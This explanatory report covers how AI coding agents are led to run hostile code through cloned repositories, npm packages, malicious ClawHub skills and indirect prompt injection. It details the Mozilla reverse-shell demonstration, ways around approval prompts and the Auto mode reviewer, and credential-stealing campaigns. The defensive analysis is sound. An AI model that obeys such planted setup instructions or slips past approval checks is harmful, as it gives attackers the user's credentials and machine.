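# Harm from AI agents that run untrusted code, and whether human confirmation prevents it

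## How an agent comes to run a stranger's code, and what that code can do

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and use the network on a user's behalf. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used and can both run on a developer's own computer. Software development relies heavily on other people's code, so an agent that has to get a project working will typically download the project, install the packages it depends on (bundles of reusable code from a public registry) and start the program. The user seldom knows who wrote all of this code. Untrusted code is code from someone the user has no reason to trust, and the term also covers instructions that lead to such code.

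If an agent runs hostile code, the code's author may gain remote access to the machine, steal passwords and keys, or copy data. Many agents therefore use approval requests, which show a person the proposed action to allow or refuse before the agent acts. Security researchers and developers disagree about how well these requests protect people. The protection depends largely on what the person can learn from the request and what the command can access once it runs.

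### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle behind Codex. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The software carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can take hundreds of calls. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, the model never touches the machine directly. A separate program carries out its calls, so any check has to be made there.

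Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix a project's failing tests. Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. Running the tests executes whatever code the project contains. An outsider may also have written any file or error message that Claude Code reads, and each one is added to the prompt and influences the next command.

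Before a command runs, the software around the agent allows it, blocks it or refers it for review. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a person is asked to approve file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), except for a built-in set of read-only commands. The person can approve an action once or create an allow rule, which permits that class of commands from then on. In Auto mode, an automated reviewer (a separate model) screens most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic has made Auto the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), so users who keep the default settings no longer check most commands themselves.

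Whoever checks a command first sees its text, and the command to install a project's dependencies looks the same whether or not those dependencies are harmless. Fixed rules have a similar weakness. Anthropic notes that a rule forbidding a command matches it only as written, so the rule can miss a different command with the same effect.

### Whose privileges the command has

An operating system limits a program largely according to the user account that started it, with little regard to who wrote it. When a developer starts an agent from a terminal, the agent runs under the developer's account, as does every command it launches and every program those commands launch. Anthropic describes what the agent can run in the terminal as "Any command you could run". So if the agent runs an installation script by an unknown author, the script can open any private keys that the developer can open.

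Vendors set limits on what an agent can reach, but these limits cover less than they appear to. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows an approval request before its file tools read or write outside the project folder. Anthropic warns that this boundary is only a prompt, and that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. The University of Vermont likewise notes that an agent can reach the same files through its file tools or its shell commands, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex (an enclosure that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach) applies to the shell tool that Codex supplies, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions* warns users that GitLab's local agents run without such isolation.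 A sandbox has to limit network access as well as file access. Anthropic notes that otherwise a compromised agent could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines.

### Routes of entry

A developer clones a repository by copying a project's folder, with its history, from a hosting service such as GitHub. Besides source code, the folder can contain configuration files that make an editor, an agent or a package manager run commands as soon as someone opens the folder or installs its dependencies. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma, whose makers set up seven of these files to run the same malicious program, including those for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and npm. VS Code and Claude Code both show a dialog the first time a user opens an unfamiliar folder. VS Code also holds back automatic tasks until the user declares the folder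 trusted, which anyone who wants to work on the project will be inclined to do.

Packages have been the most common route. npm, the main registry and installer for JavaScript, long allowed a package to run a script during installation, before the developer had used anything in it. According to Socket, a security company, almost every worm and credential stealer to hit npm since late 2025 ran during installation. GitHub, which operates npm, changed the default with version 12 in July 2026. The installer now skips dependencies' install scripts and the automatic build step for packages with native code unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). The developer reviews the skipped scripts and approves or denies each package, and npm saves these decisions in the project's settings file. Version 12 also stops fetching dependencies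 directly from code repositories or web addresses without permission, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

This removes much of the risk, but not all of it. As Robert points out, it blocks only the scripts of dependencies, so the project's own scripts still run. In a freshly cloned repository, those are a stranger's scripts too. The list of approved packages is also stored in the repository, so whoever wrote the repository could presumably approve a malicious package in advance. And a package that does nothing during installation can still do harm later, when the program loads it.

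Two routes, skills and instruction files, consist mainly of text. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular task. Attackers have published malicious skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace for them. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, sits in a project folder and contains guidance for agents working there. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents and found that all eight accepted such files from inside the project folder, and that seven added the contents to the prompt without notifying the user.

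An extension for the code editor VS Code has the same permissions as the editor, according to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, so it can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs. Microsoft scans every new extension and update with several antivirus engines, and runs extensions in an isolated virtual machine to watch their behaviour. Since early 2025, VS Code has also shown a dialog the first time a user installs an extension from an outside publisher, in which the user confirms that they trust the publisher. The dialog would not appear again if an attacker later pushed an update through that publisher's account. Editors that use other marketplaces do not get Microsoft's scans.

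### Why the agent runs it

Hostile code can travel any of these routes for quite different reasons, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about another.

An attacker can steer an agent by placing text in material it will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Lee and colleagues found openings for it in file contents, folder listings, web pages and descriptions of add-on tools, and every agent they examined had at least one. By combining these openings with other weaknesses in the software, they ran commands of their choosing in five of the eight agents and copied data from outside the project folder in four, all without a user approving anything. They carried out the attacks in a laboratory in 2025, using the agents' default settings, and anonymised the product names because the vendors were still dealing with the reports. The results show that an agent can act without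 showing the user an approval prompt, but not how often real attackers manage this or whether today's versions have the same flaws.

An agent can also run hostile code just by following the ordinary steps of setting up a project. *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a Mozilla demonstration using a repository that contained no malicious code. Claude Code gave outsiders remote access while trying to fix a setup error. A filter that looks for manipulative text would find little to flag in such a case.

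Malicious code can also come from a supplier the user has good reason to trust, if someone breaks into the supplier's publishing process. At the end of October 2026, a malicious version of the Claude Code extension appeared under Anthropic's name in the marketplace for Cursor, a code editor with AI features. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected. In March, a criminal group that Google labels UNC6780 had poisoned LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs reach language models, according to SiliconANGLE. Recognising the supplier's name doesn't protect the user in these cases, because the name is correct. Automated checks can fail in the same way. The group's malware, Dustmaker, takes identity tokens from the memory of build machines and uses them to publish infected packages with valid cryptographic certificates of origin. Google found that such packages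 can pass the automated trust checks of coding agents, according to Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*.

In practice the causes overlap. Dustmaker also plants configuration files in the hidden project folders of Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code. These files contain instructions for those tools to run malicious setup commands. The attack therefore begins with a trusted supplier and continues through text that an agent reads.

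### From first execution to lasting access

In February 2026 Microsoft described a campaign against human developers that shows what attackers do once their code is running. The attackers published repositories that looked like ordinary web projects built with the Next.js framework, some of them presented as technical tests for job applicants. Each repository could contain several triggers. One fired when the developer opened the folder in VS Code and trusted it. Another, in a modified copy of a common JavaScript library, fired when the developer started the project's test server. A third, in the application's server code, sent the attackers all the environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts, often including passwords and keys) and then ran whatever code came back. Microsoft reported no case involving an agent, but an agent asked to get such a project working would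 start the server as one of its first steps, and the trigger would fire in the same way.

All three triggers led to the same small program. It collected facts about the machine and, at regular intervals, contacted a registration server that could assign the machine an identifier for later contacts. A second program then took over and polled a different server for tasks. It ran each task in memory, which leaves few files for an investigator or virus scanner to find. The operators could use it to browse the victim's folders and upload the files they wanted in a three-step transfer.

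Attackers most often look for credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity to a service. An infostealer is malware that collects credentials and other valuable data and sends them to the attacker. On a developer's machine it searches a few places, such as environment variables, settings files in project folders, and the browser's stored logins and cookies. A stolen cookie can let a thief into a website as the logged-in user without a password. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Rubrik that stealing credentials and secrets was the main objective in about half of software supply-chain incidents. It also describes an analysis by Qualys, another security company, of an attack on 323 npm packages that targeted GitHub tokens and cloud keys. The theft succeeded even when the developer cancelled the installation, provided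 the script had already started. Credentials for AI tools have their own market, and UNC6780 sells the ones it collects to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

Exfiltration, which means sending data out of a machine or an organisation without permission, need not look suspicious. In August 2025, an infostealer named Quietvault uploaded a developer's GitHub token to a public repository on GitHub, a site that developers' machines contact all day. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, Quietvault also searched for configuration files, partly by using an AI assistant that the developer had installed.

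An infostealer works through a fixed list and can then stop. A reverse shell lets the attacker explore the machine and decide what to do next based on what they find. A shell is the program that accepts typed commands. In an ordinary remote login, the outsider connects to the machine to type commands, but with a reverse shell, the victim's machine opens the connection to the attacker. The campaign in Microsoft's report gave the attacker much the same freedom by having the machine repeatedly check for new tasks.

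The direction of the connection matters because a typical home router or office firewall blocks connections that begin outside and allows those that begin inside, since browsers, installers and update programs constantly need to make outgoing connections. Replies come back over the same connection, so an attacker can send commands as replies. A firewall can filter outgoing traffic as well, but attackers choose destinations that are awkward to block. The campaign's first downloads came from Vercel, an ordinary web-hosting service. Its later traffic went to the attackers' own servers over a port that web traffic does not normally use, and a firewall that allowed only the standard ports would have blocked it. By then the trigger in the server code could already have sent the environment variables out through Vercel.

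Persistence is a change that lets an attacker return after the first program has ended. One common method is to add the attacker's key to the list of keys that the victim's machine accepts for SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to another machine. The hijacked Claude Code extension did this, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026). It also tried to switch on the machine's SSH service, opened a reverse tunnel (an outgoing connection that can carry incoming logins) and installed a component to survive a restart. Trent notes that other campaigns have put fake programs on the machine and changed its search path, the setting that determines which program a typed command starts. The files that Dustmaker leaves in agents' project folders could serve the same purpose less noticeably, since the next session in that folder may run the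 setup commands again.

The worst damage often happens beyond the computer that ran the code. Google Cloud describes a 2025 breach to which Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, responded. An employee opened a code editor with a plugin for Nx, a popular build tool. The plugin started an update that ran Quietvault, which stole the developer's GitHub token. Someone used the token against the company's GitHub account later that day. Two days after the theft, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began exploring the account with a tool that extracts secrets from build pipelines, the automated systems that test and deploy a company's code. The tool exposed the credentials of a service account, an identity meant for software. The company had set up its Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment to let its GitHub pipelines deploy software, and on the third day the group used that access to obtain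 temporary AWS credentials. These carried far more permissions than deployment required, and the group used them to create a new role with full administrator rights, less than 72 hours after the token was stolen. It then read stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made all the company's internal repositories public.

### Why deleting the package is not enough

Deleting a malicious package removes the program that stole the credentials, but the attacker still has the copies. Any keys or programs planted elsewhere on the machine also remain, as do any cloud accounts created in the meantime. Trent advises treating every credential the affected machine could access as potentially compromised.

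Suppose a laptop holds a long-lived access key for a company's cloud account, a GitHub token and an SSH key. An agent installs a malicious package whose script copies all three within seconds. Two hours later, the developer reads a warning about the package and deletes it. Deleting the package doesn't revoke the credentials, so the thief can still use them.

The cloud key lets the thief do whatever its owner may do in the cloud account, which could include reading stored files, starting servers or creating new administrators. The developer, or whoever runs the account, has to disable the key at the cloud provider and issue a new one. They also have to look for users, roles and keys created after ten o'clock, since these can remain usable after the old key is disabled. Temporary credentials that the thief obtained with the old key may also keep working until they expire.

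The thief can use the GitHub token to read private code and, if the token permits writing, change it. As the breach at Mandiant's client shows, someone who controls a repository may also be able to make its build pipeline expose the secrets it uses. After revoking the token, the company therefore has to replace every secret those pipelines could use and check the repositories for changes that nobody on the team made.

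An SSH key pair consists of a private key on the developer's laptop and a public key listed on each server that should accept it. Deleting the private key from the laptop doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen copy, so the developer has to remove the public key from every server and hosting account that lists it. The attacker may also have added a key to the laptop's own list of accepted keys.

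Trent recommends isolating the laptop first, then revoking credentials from a different, clean machine before any deep investigation, and rebuilding the laptop from a known-good copy before anyone uses it again. New keys created on the infected laptop could be stolen too. Microsoft also recommends revoking the user's logged-in sessions on websites and cloud services, because attackers can use stolen sessions as well. Investigators can then check the cloud provider's audit log from ten o'clock onwards to see whether anyone used the key to list storage, read files in bulk or create roles. Speed matters. In the breach that Google Cloud describes, UNC6426 began working in GitHub two days after the theft, so revoking one token on the first day would probably have kept the group out of AWS.

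## The Mozilla demonstration of June 2026: remote access from a repository with no malware in it

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (25 June 2026), Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security group, described how an ordinary-looking public repository could give an attacker control of a developer's machine. They asked Claude Code to get a freshly cloned project running. Claude Code met a setup error and ran the documented fix, which opened a reverse shell to the attacker. At runtime, a setup script downloaded the command that opened the shell, so the repository did not contain it.

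### From a setup error to a reverse shell

The attack needed three pieces: some setup notes, a package that refused to start and a short script.

The setup notes described what looked like a tool for deploying software. The steps were to install the required packages and then initialise the program, which had to be done once before first use. If someone tried to use the project's Python package before initialising it, the package stopped with an error message that included the initialisation command. Plenty of legitimate software does the same, because it saves users from searching the documentation.

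The initialisation command started the script, which looked like routine preparation for a cloud service. The script fetched a value labelled as configuration and ran it as a command. The value came from the domain name system (DNS), which turns a site's name into a numeric address. Domain owners can also publish short texts there, called TXT records. The attacker's TXT record held an encoded command that opened the reverse shell.

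Claude Code read the notes, installed the requirements and tried to use the program. When it got the error, it ran the command in the error message. The developer's terminal displayed two lines, an initialisation notice and a notice that the environment was ready. An agent that followed the notes in order would have run the same command even without the error.

The notes and the error message were in plain view, and neither addressed an AI. Hall and Engelbrecht nonetheless class the attack as indirect prompt injection, and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* refers to hidden prompts. A human developer who followed the notes and the error message would have opened the same shell. With the agent, nobody had to type the command, so there was no natural moment for a person to wonder what it did.

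Through the shell, the attacker could read any keys in the developer's environment variables, such as those for Anthropic, AWS and GitHub, and set up persistent access before disconnecting. A single link in a job advertisement, a tutorial or a Slack message could reach many developers.

The attacker could also change the payload (the code that does the harm) at any time by editing the DNS record, which leaves no trace in the repository's history. If the record was empty, the script ran no payload and still reported success, so someone who tried out the project then would have seen a normal installation.

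### What each observer could see

Hall and Engelbrecht argue that the attack works because it is spread across the repository, DNS and the developer's trust in the agent, and nobody examines all three together.

A code scanner reads files without running them. In this repository it would have found a script that looks up a DNS record, and no trace of the payload, a reverse shell. But the repository did contain the line that ran whatever the lookup returned. A scanner could have a rule against that pattern, whatever text comes back, and a reviewer who understood the line would have had good reason to stop. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they conclude that no scanner would ever catch the attack and no human reviewer would ever see it.

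A network monitor would have recorded a DNS lookup, which every connected computer makes all day. The attacker's command was also encoded, so it didn't reach the machine in plain text. But the script queried a public DNS server directly instead of the one the machine normally used, so a company that allows lookups only through its own server would have blocked the query. The reverse shell then needed its own outgoing connection, which a strict firewall could also have blocked. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* says that a company with very tight network controls could catch the attack, but that most developers don't work under such controls.

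Claude Code was given an error message and a plausible fix. It could have read the script first, since the script was in the project folder, but it didn't need to do so to get the project running. It never evaluated the DNS record. The developer had even less information, just two reassuring lines in the terminal.

### What an approval request would have displayed

Hall and Engelbrecht do not name the model, the version of Claude Code or the permission mode they used. They write that there was "no suspicious command anyone had to approve". This could mean that Claude Code never asked for approval, or that it asked and the commands looked harmless. They also call the initialisation a "pre-authorised setup step", which suggests a standing permission or a lenient mode but doesn't confirm either.

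Claude Code's default at the time was almost certainly Manual mode. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a study of hostile setup instructions with data from the same month, used version 2.1.170, and Anthropic says that versions before 2.1.228 start in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change only in August. So a developer who had kept the default settings and had no allow rule covering these commands would probably have received three approval requests: to install the required packages, to start the program and to initialise it.

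Each request would have shown the command, but not a DNS record or a connection to another machine. All three would have looked like progress to a developer who had just asked for a working project. A careful developer might have checked the initialisation command against the setup notes, found it there and been reassured.

Someone who treats any program from an unfamiliar repository as a risk would have considered the requests dangerous. That person would have had as much reason to refuse the second request as the third, because starting the program already runs the stranger's package, and the attacker could have put the DNS lookup in that package instead. The developer could not tell from the wording of the commands whether to approve one and refuse the other, and would have to know something about the author or read the files.

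The automated reviewer in Auto mode would have had a similar problem. By default it blocks commands that download and run code, and reverse shells that expose a local service to the internet, but it allows the installation of dependencies that a project declares. When Claude Code sends an action for review, it leaves out the contents of files the agent has read and the output of earlier commands. Anthropic does this so that hostile text in a file cannot manipulate the reviewer, but here it would also have kept the script and the DNS lookup out of the review. The reviewer might still have blocked the initialisation command without that information. A separate check scans command output for suspicious content before it reaches the agent, but it would have had little to flag in this case.

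### Can an agent show everything a command will run?

Hall and Engelbrecht propose that agents show what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script the command starts and anything that script fetches. They also advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever the agent recommends.

Showing the script would have helped in Mozilla's own example. The command started the package and the package started the script, so an agent had only a few short files to read before asking for approval. It could then have told the developer that the script runs whatever text a certain DNS record contains. A developer with some knowledge of security would probably have refused.

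Larger projects are harder to review, because installing their requirements can bring in hundreds of packages, and nobody can read them all in an approval request. The agent could summarise them, but then the person depends on the agent to notice the dangerous part. Even in theory, no general method can work out in advance everything an arbitrary program will do.

Fetched content is a different problem, because it may not exist yet when the person decides. An agent could look up the DNS record, decode the text and display it, but the attacker could change the record before the script made its own lookup, or run a server that gives different answers to different requests. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes this weakness in skills. If a skill tells the agent to download and run code, a reviewer can inspect only that instruction, and the skill's author can supply harmless code during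 the review and malicious code afterwards. Similarly, if a script requests a package without specifying a version, the attacker can publish a malicious version after the script has passed review.

The agent's software could close part of this gap by fetching the content once, showing that copy to the person and letting the script use only that copy. This would require running the script in some kind of sandbox that intercepts its network requests. The fetched code might also fetch more code. With a reverse shell, the attacker types the most damaging commands only after the connection opens. The display could at best show a command that connects to an unknown machine, which is reason enough to refuse if the person recognises what the command does.

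A more modest version of the proposal looks practical. When an agent cannot show what a command will run, it can at least warn that the command will run content from outside the repository, and that somebody else can change that content at any time. In the Mozilla demonstration, this warning would have given the developer the key fact. The agent would still have to find the code that fetches this content, and a determined attacker could make that much harder than it was here.

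### How far the evidence goes

Hall and Engelbrecht describe one successful run. They don't say how many attempts they made, so the success rate is unknown, and they report no victims. 0DIN markets a security scanner for AI systems and runs a bug bounty programme, and the report promotes both. This commercial interest is more of a reason to be wary of the sweeping claims about scanners and reviewers than of the mechanism, which is simple enough that a reader can follow why it works.

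Some later accounts overstated what the demonstration showed. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies it as an incident with direct harm to developers, although the entry describes only potential harm. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) more accurately calls it a proof of concept. The article's recommendations include approval gates for shell commands, which in this case would have shown the developer the harmless-looking commands.

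SecurityWeek, eWeek and Tom's Hardware carried no reply from Anthropic. In its general security guidance, Anthropic recommends running scripts in virtual machines and warns that no system is completely immune to attack.

Later experiments suggest that other coding agents share Claude Code's weakness. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested a repository whose realistic setup page led agents to run what looked like a verification script. As in the Mozilla demonstration, the page contained no text aimed at an AI. The attack succeeded against several coding assistants. A second version in the study used crude orders addressed to AI agents, and no assistant refused to run either version on the basis of its content. According to the study, cloning the repository is the decisive step, because the agent then treats the attacker's files like any other project code.

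*Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports success rates, which the Mozilla report lacks, though for different attacks. When agents were asked to prepare a project's environment and the attack was hidden in a configuration file, it succeeded in 31.0% of runs with Codex and GPT-5.4. The rate was 17.1% with the same model in OpenCode, another coding agent, so the software around the model seems to matter a good deal. It was 5.6% with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6, which also raised an alert in 38.9% of runs. When agents were asked to run the project's tests and the attack was in a test file, the success rate rose to 51.3% for Codex and 12.5% for Claude Code, and both raised alerts less often. Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that the Mozilla attack would work every time, but its actual rate can't be inferred from them, because an attack whose payload arrives only at run time leaves the agent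 less to notice.

The closest test of Auto mode came in August. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports an attack by security researcher Johann Rehberger, who puts its success rate at 80%. Rehberger tricked Claude Code into unpacking a downloaded archive and running code that loaded a standard Python component. Python also loaded a malicious file from the archive because the file shared its name with another standard component. Here too, the visible command looked harmless, and the harm came from a separate file. In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but Auto mode blocked the command.

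## Malicious skills on ClawHub: credential theft at scale

Unlike the Mozilla attack, which has no known victims, ClawHavoc was a criminal campaign. At the end of January 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. Most of these skills led users to install an infostealer. The security company Koi Security (2026) named the campaign and disclosed it on 1 February.

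OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gained 60,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, within four days of being renamed for the last time on 29 January. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* says that users often give it access to their whole disk and terminal for convenience.

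### How the skills reached the marketplace

In January, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish on ClawHub with almost no security review, according to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*. Antiy, a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January and counts 386 more uploaded by seven accounts on 31 January. OpenSourceMalware also counted 386, but dated the uploads from 31 January to 2 February. One account posted a new malicious skill every few minutes, which suggests it used a script.

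The attackers advertised skills that OpenClaw's users wanted. In Koi Security's audit, 111 of the malicious skills offered cryptocurrency tools and 57 offered help with YouTube videos. Another 29 used misspellings or variants of ClawHub's name. Many came with 500 to 700 lines of documentation, which Antiy thinks the attackers wrote with AI.

The attackers also cloned skills and republished them under slightly different names to make them seem legitimate and widely used, according to Bitdefender findings reported by SecurityBrief UK. Koi Security's list includes 29 versions of one YouTube summariser whose names differ only by a random suffix. Bitdefender also suspects that the attackers hijacked several established GitHub accounts, which would let them get past a minimum account age requirement. One of the suspected accounts dates from 2016 and published both clean and malicious skills.

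### Deceiving the person or directing the agent

Of the 341 malicious skills in Koi Security's first audit, 338 depended on deceiving a person. Nearly all of these belonged to ClawHavoc and worked the same way. The documentation listed a helper program as a prerequisite. To install it, Mac users had to copy a command from a web page and paste it into their terminal. The command displayed an official-looking address, while its encoded part downloaded the malware. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which keeps antivirus software from scanning the contents. In a variant that Bitdefender describes, the agent displayed a fake error message and presented the command as the fix.

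Human confirmation does little against this trick. The user ran the command outside the agent, so the agent's software had no action to pause for approval. Even if an approval request had appeared, the user would have already believed the program was necessary. Antiy argues that technically skilled users are especially vulnerable because they are used to installing extra components to get AI tools working.

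The other three skills attacked through the agent. Two of them searched Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and the search worked. The attacker had added an instruction around line 180 of the code that downloaded and ran a program, which opened a reverse shell. When the user asked about a market, the agent ran the script. An approval request would have shown the agent starting the search the user just asked for. The third skill posed as a weather assistant and sent the attacker OpenClaw's settings file, which can hold the user's keys for paid AI models.

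The two kinds overlap. An agent with terminal access can read a list of prerequisites and install them itself, which is why *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats one of the ClawHavoc skills as an attack on the agent. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from June in which a skill called DeepSeek-Claw tricked both developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. When the agent does the installing, an approval request can at least show the strange command to a person who has not yet decided to run it.

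Whether the user sees an approval request depends on the software. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a demonstration from December 2025 in which a skill ran ransomware. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. OpenClaw has approval requests for single commands, but Li and colleagues list four flaws that let attackers bypass them. In one, choosing "allow always" approved an outer command, and an attacker could later replace the command inside it without triggering a new request.

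### What the thieves took

On Macs the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent through Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It used a fake system dialog to get the user's password. It then collected keychain passwords, browser passwords and cookies, SSH keys, command history, Telegram chats, documents, and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows malware recorded keystrokes and could capture API keys, including those the agent used.

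The owner of a stolen API key can revoke it, but nobody can revoke the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet. If that key is stolen, the wallet's owner has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

### Why the counts disagree

Reports on ClawHavoc put the number of malicious skills at 341, 824, almost 900 or 1,184, and their share of the marketplace between 8% and 20%. Most of the disagreement arises because the companies counted different things at different times. ClawHub opened in January with fewer than 2,000 skills and had nearly 50,000 by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

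| Who counted | When | Malicious skills | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Antiy CERT | up to 5 February | 1,184 | all past uploads, total not given | none given |
| Bitdefender | early 2026 | almost 900 | about 5,000 | nearly 20% |
| Koi Security | 16 February | 824 | over 10,700 | about 8% |

Koi Security's count of malicious skills rose from 341 to 824 in two weeks, but the percentage fell because ClawHub had almost quadrupled in size. Antiy's count of 1,184 is the highest because Antiy searched ClawHub's history and included skills that the operators had already removed. That count is older than Koi Security's 824, although Li and colleagues present it as the later total, so the three figures do not show how the campaign grew.

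The 20% figure fits the registry's size for only a brief period. Ou and colleagues cite a March statement by Cisco that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of the registry. At that share, the registry would have held about 4,000 skills, but ClawHub had passed 10,700 by mid-February. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a figure of 17%, which Bitdefender reported in early February for the skills it had analysed by then.

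The counts also depend on the standard of proof. Bitdefender's total came from an automated scan, and its researchers studied only about 400 packages closely. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) counts only the 76 malicious skills that researchers confirmed by hand in a historical copy of ClawHub. That figure is a minimum because they did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged.

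Sources also differ on how many malicious skills came from the busiest account, hightower6eu. Bitdefender attributes 354 to it and Antiy 677. Antiy's timeline probably explains the difference, since it lists 354 uploads on 31 January alone.

### How common malicious skills are, and how new

Outside ClawHub, malicious skills seem to have been much rarer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two directories of skills hosted on GitHub. They searched the files for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake keys and manually reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills collected, and the directories removed them all.

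The real number may be higher, because Liu and colleagues did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each run lasted at most a minute. ClawHavoc's main trick was to persuade users to paste a command, and the test may have been poor at detecting this because a container has no user. Still, the gap between 0.16% and Koi Security's 12% is too large for method alone to explain. Koi Security examined a small, new marketplace a day after a mass upload, while the two directories covered more than 11,000 GitHub repositories.

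The malicious skills used two main strategies. Some contained code that stole credentials, and others used written instructions to change how the agent behaved. Skills that did one tended not to do the other. A single actor, who imitated well-known brands, made 54.1% of the 157 skills.

Guo and colleagues found even more concentration among 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills, and 86.3% of the skills relied on a fake prerequisite. Part of the concentration comes from the sampling method, which favours prolific attackers because the researchers started with skills named in public reports and then looked for others by the same accounts. But Antiy's list is also concentrated, with two accounts responsible for 90% of the packages.

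Most of the 703 skills did what malicious packages had done for years. One skill in Liu and colleagues' collection posed as a calculator and contained the same reverse shell as an older package on PyPI, the public registry for Python, with only the attacker's address changed. The timing is new. Malicious packages usually run when someone installs or loads them, but a malicious skill runs while the agent is working on a task, when reading a password file can pass for part of logging in.

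Only twelve of the 703 skills attacked the agent itself, for instance by changing its goals or by making every later session run the attacker's code. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined a different, more varied collection of 82 skills, each with a hidden payload behind a harmless cover story. Thirty-four were malicious installers, and others stole credentials, intercepted the user's messages or disabled safety controls.

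### What ClawHub changed, and what scanners catch

By 3 February ClawHub's maintainers had removed many of the malicious skills by hand, but Antiy found 60 still available two days later. Steinberger added a reporting feature that automatically hides a skill once three users report it. Antiy called this necessary but far from sufficient. It works only after several people have noticed something wrong, and by then others may have run the skill.

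By the end of May, ClawHub had introduced automated checks on skills before they enter its catalogue. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) describes three scanners and their results for 67,453 skills. VirusTotal checks files against about 70 antivirus engines. A second scanner looks for risky patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests are risky. Another language model weighs the results and gives a verdict.

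The scanners rarely agreed. More than half the marketplace, 35,600 skills, had a warning from at least one scanner, but only 468 skills (0.69% of the marketplace) had one from all three. For 81.9% of the flagged skills, the warning came from only one scanner. Most of these warnings came from SkillSpector, which flags skills that could do a lot of damage, whatever the author intended. The final verdict was "suspicious" for 37.8% of skills and "malicious" for 206. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of those 206 and SkillSpector 14, while 50 had no warning from any scanner. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, argue that a marketplace should therefore not rely on one scanner. Their data cannot show which scanner was right, because the published verdicts are also automated.

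Guo and colleagues tested scanners on skills they had verified as malicious or harmless. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 skills from real attacks, most of which delivered conventional malware. It caught only 21.6% of the full set of 3,944 malicious skills, most of which the researchers had generated to cover other kinds of attack. A Sentry scanner that uses a language model caught 98.4% of the full set, but it also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless skills, or almost a quarter. At that rate, it would flag more than 15,000 harmless skills on ClawHub, and its warnings would be of little help to someone deciding whether to install a skill.

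### Cloned skills in July 2026

A check before publication cannot catch a skill that becomes malicious later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes such a campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. An attacker copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and its skills. The copied skills appeared on the registry by 5 July and began gaining installs while their files were still clean. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide, and the skills were on the registry's trending list the same day.

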